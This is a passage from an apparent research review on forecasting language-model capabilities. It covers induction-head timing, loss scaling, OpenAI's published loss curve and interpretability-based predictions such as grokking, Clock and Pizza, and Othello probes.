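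The same network also became able to answer different prompts for the same task at different times. A benchmark score averaged over thousands of prompts should therefore rise more gradually than performance on individual prompts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) similarly reports that many breakthroughs in loss disappear when the losses are averaged into one curve, much as the quantization model supposes.

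Baherwani and colleagues also built two artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, a network reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of 1s. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. One drop came just after two attention heads settled on the right positions for a single output bit. With 32 bits in place of 16, networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps except the easiest cases, where an output depends on one input bit or on all of them.

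The other task used cellular automata, in which each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The network had to infer which of 256 rules applied. It took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, and with 512-cell rows it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct positions, the network started improving after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

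Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head has an independent chance of finding a useful pattern. If that chance were 5%, at least one head would find the pattern 34% of the time in a network with 8 heads and 81% of the time in one with 32. That would explain why larger networks are more likely to succeed but not certain to. The evidence is limited because all the Pythia models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, the skills were elementary, and the artificial patterns depended on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to search by content.

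### How much varies between runs

Results from the same family of models look much less random when averaged over whole benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released most of these runs, found that accuracy at each model size was similar for nearly every seed. The only two outliers among the 50 runs both had sudden spikes in their loss. As in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, however, runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

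Size may also matter less than the results from small models suggest. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked four simple skills in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Models of most sizes learned a given skill after a similar amount of text. On the John and Mary task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest were slower. Larger models may learn such skills sooner only up to a certain size, which is about where the seed experiment stopped.

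Models also learn skills in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models from four families on 91 small tasks. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers could also reconstruct the learning curve of a combined task, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, from the curves of tasks that the model represents in a similar way. The reconstructions accounted for 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method requires a model that can already do the task, so researchers can't yet use it to forecast a new ability.

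### Forecasting when induction will appear

For induction heads, researchers have made two kinds of forecast. Aoyama and colleagues need only the training settings. If B is the number of passages in each update and C the length of a passage in tokens, the number of updates before induction heads form is roughly

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where T is a constant, about e^13.26. Doubling B cuts the number of updates by 23%, but each update then uses twice as much text, so the model needs about 55% more text in total. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's settings the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. The heads actually appear somewhere between 1.07 and 2.1 billion, so the estimate is early but of the right order.

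In this formula, induction appears earlier when passages are longer. But Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified setting, the waiting time grows with the square of the passage length. The results likely differ because a longer passage of real text contains more repetition to learn from, while a longer passage in an artificial task mainly gives the head more places to search.

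A formula based only on a run's settings makes the same prediction for every random seed about when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the timing for individual runs. He trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language containing repeated sequences. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. He used the previous-token head as an early warning sign because it is the first half of the induction mechanism and forms earlier.

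The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the loss curve, which Howe chose in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the jump was already under way.

Howe's forecasts were better than a simple guess, but not by an enormous margin. Guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe calibrated his forecasts on half the runs and gave intervals about 300 steps wide for the other half. All 15 of those runs fell within their intervals.

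Howe also checked for false alarms, which most earlier work on warning signs had not done. He trained networks that could not develop induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for another reason. In that language, the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not develop induction. When he also required an early sign of copying in the network's behaviour, the false alarms disappeared and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

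Two blind tests on new settings went well, with 19 of 20 runs inside their intervals. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. Howe found that the ratio of the two times was much steadier:

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, induction should appear around step 5,950, probably between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule then passed a blind test on five more runs.

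This forecast requires looking inside the network, and someone must already have worked out the mechanism. In earlier grokking experiments, Howe tried an indicator that needed no labelled examples. It seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but on fresh runs it raised false alarms and turned out to detect mostly his own interventions.

Howe acknowledges that these networks are very different from frontier models. Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A lab trains its largest model once, so it has no repeated runs to calibrate an alarm and no blocked runs to count false alarms. He thinks a library of deliberately blocked runs would be the most useful thing a lab could borrow from his work. Any change in the training method might also shift the timing. Nobody knows why the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the ability, or whether that fraction would hold for another ability.

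### Abilities that come and go

Both forecasts concern when an ability first appears, which matters less if the ability can later disappear. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, on prompts with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contained solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, but the correct answer is 8. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

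The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so strict scoring did not cause them. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. One further training step barely changed the answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which dominates. Induction heads may be among the shallow mechanisms. In another version of the test, all the worked examples have the same answer, and the test checks whether the model wrongly repeats it.

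The binary search for when an ability emerges would be misleading here, because it assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has gained it. The simple skills in the Pythia experiment did persist, but harder ones in larger models may not. In these cases the network seems to have both responses available, and the forecaster has to predict which one the finished model will favour.

### An experiment that could settle it

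The field needs an experiment that tests whether models differing only in their initial parameters gain an ability at the same point in training. Madaan, Singh and colleagues at Meta came close in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), for which they trained ten such models with 7 billion parameters each. On most benchmarks the models' scores varied by less than a percentage point. But training stopped at 210 billion tokens, when all ten were still scoring at about the level of guessing on the usual form of MMLU. A 13-billion-parameter model that the team trained for longer suddenly improved on it at around 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and in the probability it gave to the correct answer. Nobody knows whether ten models like that one would have improved at the same point.

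To find out, a lab could train at least ten models at each of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters or more, and continue well past the expected jump. The runs should differ in both their initial parameters and the order of their data, with frequent checkpoints and continuous scores as well as strict ones. The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the runs should show |
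|---|---|
| Scoring | Every run improves steadily on the continuous scores |
| A fixed threshold of size | Runs of the same size succeed or fail together |
| Chance | Runs of the same size split into two groups, and the share of successes rises with size |

Different explanations could be right for different abilities. Two teams could register forecasts before the jumps happen, one using loss and smaller models and the other using precursors inside the model. Including some training runs where the jump is deliberately prevented would show how often each team raises false alarms.

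Training ten 13-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly two and a half times what GPT-3 took, and a leading lab could easily afford it. Ten runs would be enough to reveal an even split between runs that develop an ability and runs that don't, but if only one run in twenty develops it, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten would.

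## Do loss and small models foretell what larger models can do?

A team that registered a forecast for such an experiment, using loss and smaller models, would have to predict how low the larger model's loss will fall and then what a model with that loss can do. Forecasters have a good record of predicting loss but a patchy record of predicting capabilities.

### Forecasting the loss

The best-known success is still OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, so one curve could fit them all. But developers constantly change their methods, and a curve fitted to the old method may not fit the new one.

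Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that barely help small models, or even harm them somewhat, but help more as computing power grows. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tried it only at the smaller size might well drop it.

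Two power laws are enough to produce this effect. Suppose the loss above its floor is C^(−0.05) for an old design and 1.1·C^(−0.07) for a new one, where C is computing power in multiples of the smallest experiment:

| Computing power | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The new design is 10% worse in the smallest experiment and 13% better in the largest. A developer who trained small models at several sizes and measured their loss precisely enough would see that the new design's loss falls faster. The difference in slope is less than 5% of the loss for each tenfold increase in computing power, which is easy to miss over a short range of sizes.

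A developer can forecast loss well as long as the training method stays the same, and less well when it changes. Outsiders have a harder time forecasting it because they usually don't know the method or how much computing power was used.

### From a level of loss to an ability

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would still need to predict a model's abilities from that loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the best case that this can be done, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one trained briefly if their losses matched.

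Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on two multiple-choice exams, and scored near zero on two versions of GSM8K, until their loss fell below about 2.2. Scores then began to rise. The threshold on the exams remained when they used continuous metrics, so strict scoring doesn't explain it. They proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If abilities depend on loss, that would explain why the model size at which they appear has been so unstable. Better data and longer training let a small model reach a loss that once required a large one, and so gain the same ability.

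A forecaster can combine such a threshold with a scaling law. If the loss is

L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

where L∞ is the floor and C₀ and α are constants, and the ability appears when L falls to η, then it appears at

C = C₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The exponent −1/α makes this formula sensitive to small errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 above the floor and α is 0.15. If the true threshold is 0.1 lower than the forecaster thinks, the ability will need about 4.4 times as much computing power as predicted. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method predicted thresholds to within 0.1 on all four of their benchmarks. In this example, an error of 0.1 would leave a developer unsure whether the ability will arrive with the next model or the one after.

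The loss of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so another lab can't look up its own loss on the same curve. Average loss also doesn't fully determine what a model can do. When Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of a small model from many random seeds, the versions' scores on exam questions split into groups, but their ordinary training loss did not. The OLMo model that Wen and colleagues followed went from 81% to 0% and back on one test during about 2% of its training up to that point, probably too briefly for the average loss to change much. Du and colleagues' curve may hold for broad exams, which average over many skills, but fail for single behaviours.

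### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests add the difficulty, mentioned earlier, that scores depend on the wrong answers too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve benchmarks. A mark on such a test is the end of a chain of calculations:

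1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the right answer's share.
4. Give a mark if that share is the largest.

They measured how closely each quantity tracked computing power, question by question. The relationship was strongest at the first step and weakened along the chain. The damage comes mainly from the third and fourth steps. Here is an invented example of two models answering one question:

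| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1% | 8% |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.3% | 10%, 1%, 1% |
| Right answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is eight times as likely to produce the right answer, but it is scored as wrong. It has learned what sort of answer fits the question, which also raises the probability it gives to one of the wrong options.

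Loss can't capture this because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. It is the same whether the model spread the remaining probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens or put most of it on one plausible wrong answer. The Brier score removes some apparent jumps but doesn't help here, since it also uses the shares from the third step. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, and found enough regularity in them to think this might work.

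Tests that let a model write its own answer avoid part of the problem. If a developer samples many answers and counts how many are right, the expected score is the total probability the model gives to right answers. This may be one reason OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores went well. Averaging over many questions also helps, because fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers partly cancel out. This is consistent with Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts of multiple-choice scores, which were off by about 4 percentage points on average.

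Judged by such errors, predictions of test scores have been fairly good. But in most cases the researchers chose the tests and already had the large models when they made the predictions, and several groups left out results that were noisy or too close to random guessing. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 and Ruan and colleagues' check against later models are unusual because the predictions were made before the results were available.

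### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026, Pachocki extended the argument from small research models to the largest commercial ones by releasing the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. He proposed that all developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He argues that tracking progress in training "better compressors" is key to understanding advances in AI.

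He calls a text predictor a compressor because the two are mathematically equivalent. A program can use a model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions make a smaller file. On OpenAI's code, GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904, or 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876, or 1.26 bits. A million tokens of code would take up about 163 kilobytes with GPT-4o and 158 with GPT-4.5. Differences this small can separate generations of models, so a forecast of loss has to be very accurate to be useful.

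Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained usable while many benchmarks became obsolete. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it "fascinating" that loss, which measures only next-token prediction, still correlates so well with how good the models seem in practice.

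Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the release, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on the curve, although they are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was a far more capable product, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training. The loss began to improve substantially again only with GPT-5.3.

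The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, as objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. This is too strong for benchmarks, since Snell and colleagues predicted where a few scores would start to rise. It is much harder to dispute for the abilities that people now care about. A correlation noticed after the models exist is not a forecast, and neither Lorica nor Raschka says that anyone had predicted the loss at which models would, for example, find serious flaws in software.

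### What happened in early 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the shape of the curve within days. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year mean that the probability a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before that point and about 17% a year after it. The exact ratio between the slopes depends on the method. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

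If the new rate lasted, extending the older line for a year beyond February 2026 would give an error of about 0.13, nearly five times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An ordinary scaling law wouldn't have suggested an acceleration either. If computing power (C) grows fourfold every year and the loss above its floor follows C^(−0.05), that excess loss shrinks by about 7% a year, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. For the decline to speed up this much, a developer has to increase computing power much faster than before or find better methods.

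The simplest explanation for the bend is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the bend fits what was already public. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply its accumulated research and use computing power that had been unused. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

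Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check on gw's account, since a problem in OpenAI's pretraining should not have affected a competitor. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's explanation for most of the bend, though both companies could also share a smaller acceleration.

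Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. The division of text into tokens could also cause errors. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 and another divides it into 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.00, both compress the passage to the same length, but the second appears worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for that. If longer tokens made the later models look worse, the flat part of the curve should be steeper and the ratio of seven should be lower. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so that change can't have caused a bend in 2026.

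Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the number of operations used in training. If the new points lie on the old curve, OpenAI only used more computing power, and its staff could probably have forecast the loss from small models, as they did for GPT-4. If the points lie below the curve, OpenAI improved its methods, and a forecast would have needed small models trained with the improved methods.

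### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that nobody uses the model at that stage. Reinforcement learning comes next, and it can change what the model can do without changing the base model's loss.

His comparison sets losses on OpenAI's code beside scores on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

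| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these four models but ranks third by capability. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they scored 15 to 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Pachocki's measure fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 better. Neither is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had both the lower loss and the higher score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

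The opposite mismatch appears in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. Techkoll reports that two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, did not change pace at that time. In a research note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts the next token and in how well the finished model uses a long series of tokens to work something out. Loss measures only the first, but both indexes also depend on the second because they don't limit how much a model writes. If OpenAI mainly improved the second until 2025 and the first after that, its scores could have risen steadily while its loss stayed flat and then fell steeply.

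This is a hypothesis from a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but it accounts for both mismatches. A forecaster who accepts it needs to predict two quantities, and only one has a well-tested scaling law.

### How much improves at a fixed loss?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to put a number on everything that loss leaves out. He used 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a straight-line formula:

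score = a − b · loss + c · date

The score is the finished model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the date is its release date in years, and a, b and c are constants. The fit gave c = 6.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model should score about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so c is 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

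The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss and date together track a model's overall ability closely. This fit is weaker evidence that the formula can forecast the next leading model, because the models vary widely in size, and it is easier to tell an 8-billion-parameter model from one with a trillion parameters than to tell two of the largest apart. The 52% figure also compares a trend among all 19 models with a trend among only the best, and developers of weaker models may have gained more, or less, from post-training than the leaders did. Ivanov himself doubts that the figure applies to closed models, especially if developers could improve them only through post-training.

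Ord had objected that OpenAI's curve, which measures loss on a sample of code, would exaggerate the progress of recent models because they train on more code. In one of his checks, Ivanov measured loss on three collections of text, one of code, one from the web and one miscellaneous. The result barely depended on which he used, so OpenAI's choice of code is probably not a serious flaw, at least for models like the ones he tested.

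The relation between loss and ability could also change if a lot came to depend on it, for example if companies agreed to limits based on loss, as Pachocki proposes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any sample containing a Z, because loss is an average of −log p and p is zero for every token that contains a Z. That trick would be obvious, but there are subtler ones, and some legitimate changes have the same effect, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

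According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki anticipated several of these problems: labs are hard to compare, loss is far removed from tests that anyone can act on, some gains come from outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible on a given text. Larsen and colleagues worry most about the gains from outside pretraining. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, and someone who watched only the loss would get no warning of that.

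### Forecasts that would settle each question

Testing whether loss can be forecast is fairly simple. Before a large training run, a lab would file its predicted loss with an outside body, along with a range, the planned computing power and any new methods. Every lab should measure loss on the same text, in bits per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a dataset fairly easily. At present each company measures its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, which would be a first step.

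The predictions would have to be accurate to about 0.01 to be useful, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ by 0.028. They should also be more accurate than simply extending the previous trend. Runs that use new methods matter most, because small models have already predicted loss well where the methods stayed the same. If the actual loss fell within a narrow stated range in nine out of ten such runs, it would be fair to say that developers can forecast loss.

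Testing whether a model's loss predicts its abilities requires a different experiment. A lab could take pairs of base models that reached the same loss in different ways, such as a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly, or one built with 2024 methods and one built with 2026 methods. It would give both models in each pair identical post-training and let them write the same number of tokens per answer. If Du and colleagues are right, the two should do equally well on every test. Large differences would mean that loss misses something important about the base models, since the post-training was identical. Ivanov's data can't separate the effects of the base model from those of post-training, because his later models differ from the earlier ones in both.

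To make real forecasts, the lab would also have to name tasks that every current model fails and state the loss at which it expects models to succeed at each. The list would have to include some tasks that it expects the next model to fail too. This would test predictions about known tasks, but Yudkowsky's complaint also covers abilities that nobody thinks to list. To measure those, an independent group could record the abilities that users and testers discover in the first six months after release, then count how many appeared on any list registered before training.

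## Have internal explanations predicted behaviour before it was seen?

Researchers who have studied the insides of earlier models could also register forecasts. Those forecasts are useful only if internal explanations can predict behaviour no one has seen yet, and explaining behaviour already seen is weak evidence that they can. Even the short descriptions that Krakauer and colleagues look for can seem predictive just because someone adjusted them to fit the results.

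A strict standard would count a prediction as a success only if:

- the researchers stated it before they saw the result;
- it concerned inputs that nobody had tried, or the effects of further training;
- it was more accurate than the guess of a sensible outsider, who can use the model freely but can't look inside.

If a model gets 99% of sums right, someone who knows only this can predict that it will get the next one right and seldom be mistaken. To do better, someone who knows how the model adds has to identify some of the sums it will get wrong.

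### Addition on a clock

The network that researchers have explained most thoroughly does only modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but in a typical case of grokking, it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%.

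By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 8 is at 240°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

9 → (0, −1)  8 → (−0.5, −0.87)

It then combines the two numbers using a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

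cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0 − 0.87 = −0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

The point (−0.87, 0.5) is at 150°, the position of 5. This is the correct answer, because eight hours after nine o'clock is five o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point. The answer 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, on the opposite side, scores −1.

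With 113 numbers around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number along scores about −2. When the researchers removed everything but these five circles from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, so their explanation leaves out very little that helps the network's performance.

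They then looked back over the training run, measuring how well the network did with only the five circles and how badly it did on its training pairs without them. By both measures, the circles began to matter at about the 1,400th pass, while test performance stayed flat until about the 9,400th. So for about 8,000 passes the network was forming a general method of addition that did not show in its test performance.

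That apparent warning, though long, does not meet the standard, because Nanda and colleagues knew which circles to track only after examining the finished network. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other early signs, such as attention heads in a language model that began to follow grammatical relations before the model improved on a grammar test. It concludes that nearly all the evidence of internal changes preceding behaviour is retrospective. Howe's blind forecasts of induction in two-layer networks are an exception.

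### A forecast that networks would lose an ability

A theory of grokking has produced a better example of advance prediction. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note that such a network can get its training pairs right either by memorising them or by calculating the answers. Training usually includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters slightly and so favours whichever mechanism gives confident answers with smaller parameters. Memorising more pairs takes larger parameters, but the parameters needed for addition don't grow with the number of pairs.

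Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising requires one unit for every 100 pairs and calculating requires 15 units in total. Calculating then requires fewer units than memorising once there are more than 1,500 pairs. Grokking occurs above that threshold because the network memorises quickly, takes longer to learn to calculate, and then shifts to calculating because it requires fewer units.

From this, Varma and colleagues predicted an effect that they believed nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. If a network has already learned to calculate, and training continues on a set of pairs smaller than the threshold, it should go back to memorising and fail the test again. They also predicted that the failure would set in sharply around the threshold and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy. Experiments confirmed all three predictions for modular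 addition, and ungrokking also appeared in other tasks.

An outsider would probably not have predicted that the network would forget how to add when trained on fewer of the same examples. Engineers know that networks can forget an old skill when they learn new material, but this network was given no new material. Someone who thought it had mastered addition for good would have expected no change.

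Under the theory, networks could also end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms, though it did not strictly imply that any would. Of 200 training runs near the threshold, at least six clearly settled at intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%.

Varma and colleagues published their predictions together with the results, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. Their theory is also incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Even so, this is the clearest success so far, and it used surprisingly little of the explanation. The trigonometry helped the researchers check which mechanism a network contained, but the prediction depended only on there being two mechanisms, one of which becomes less efficient as the data grow. This is a good example of coarse-graining. The success will be harder to repeat in a language model, because the theory needs two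 groups of mechanisms with a clear gap in efficiency between them, and a language model has many mechanisms with a wide range of efficiencies.

### Similar networks, different methods

An explanation of one network can help predict another only if both work in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can differ in how they work even when they learn the same simple task, modular addition. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. A network with normal attention scored perfectly using the method described above, which they call the Clock. A network whose attention could not vary with the input also scored perfectly, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

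The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4, since 12 counts as 0 on a clock. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, like working out which slice of pizza an olive is on.

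This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs therefore have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The Clock network's errors did not depend on that distance.

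Here, knowing the mechanism lets us predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, which we could not do by comparing two perfect scores. The prediction was only partly made in advance, because the researchers had already noticed traces of the same pattern in the intact network's outputs.

The findings are less encouraging about whether an explanation of one model applies to another. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Most of the others used methods that the researchers left for future study. The researchers deliberately varied the strength of the attention, and in some experiments the width of the network, so these figures don't show how often a standard design would use each method. But someone who had fully explained one of these networks would often have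 been wrong to assume that the next one worked the same way.

Zhong and colleagues found that, across networks, stronger attention favours the Clock mechanism, and that wider networks need stronger attention to develop it. A rule like this about when each mechanism forms may be more useful for predicting the next model than a complete account of one network.

### The Othello network

A second well-studied case concerns Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without showing it the board or the rules.

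On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, small separate networks that used its activity to classify each square as black, white or empty. In the best layer, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for similar probes trained on an untrained network.

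A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried changing it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to alter.
2. They adjusted its activity in small steps until the probe reported a different state for that square.
3. They let the network continue and compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board.

Errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had not affected the network's choices. The researchers also tested 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and errors averaged 0.06.

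The impossible boards come close to meeting the standard. Li and colleagues could predict exactly which moves the network should choose in positions that an outsider could not have given it, because no list of legal moves leads to them. The experiment that replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same kind of evidence. But both successful predictions were about networks that researchers had altered. In an ordinary game, an outsider who knows the rules can predict that the network will make a legal move and be right 99.99% of the time. Knowing about the internal board would improve on that only if it revealed when the network was about to make an illegal move.

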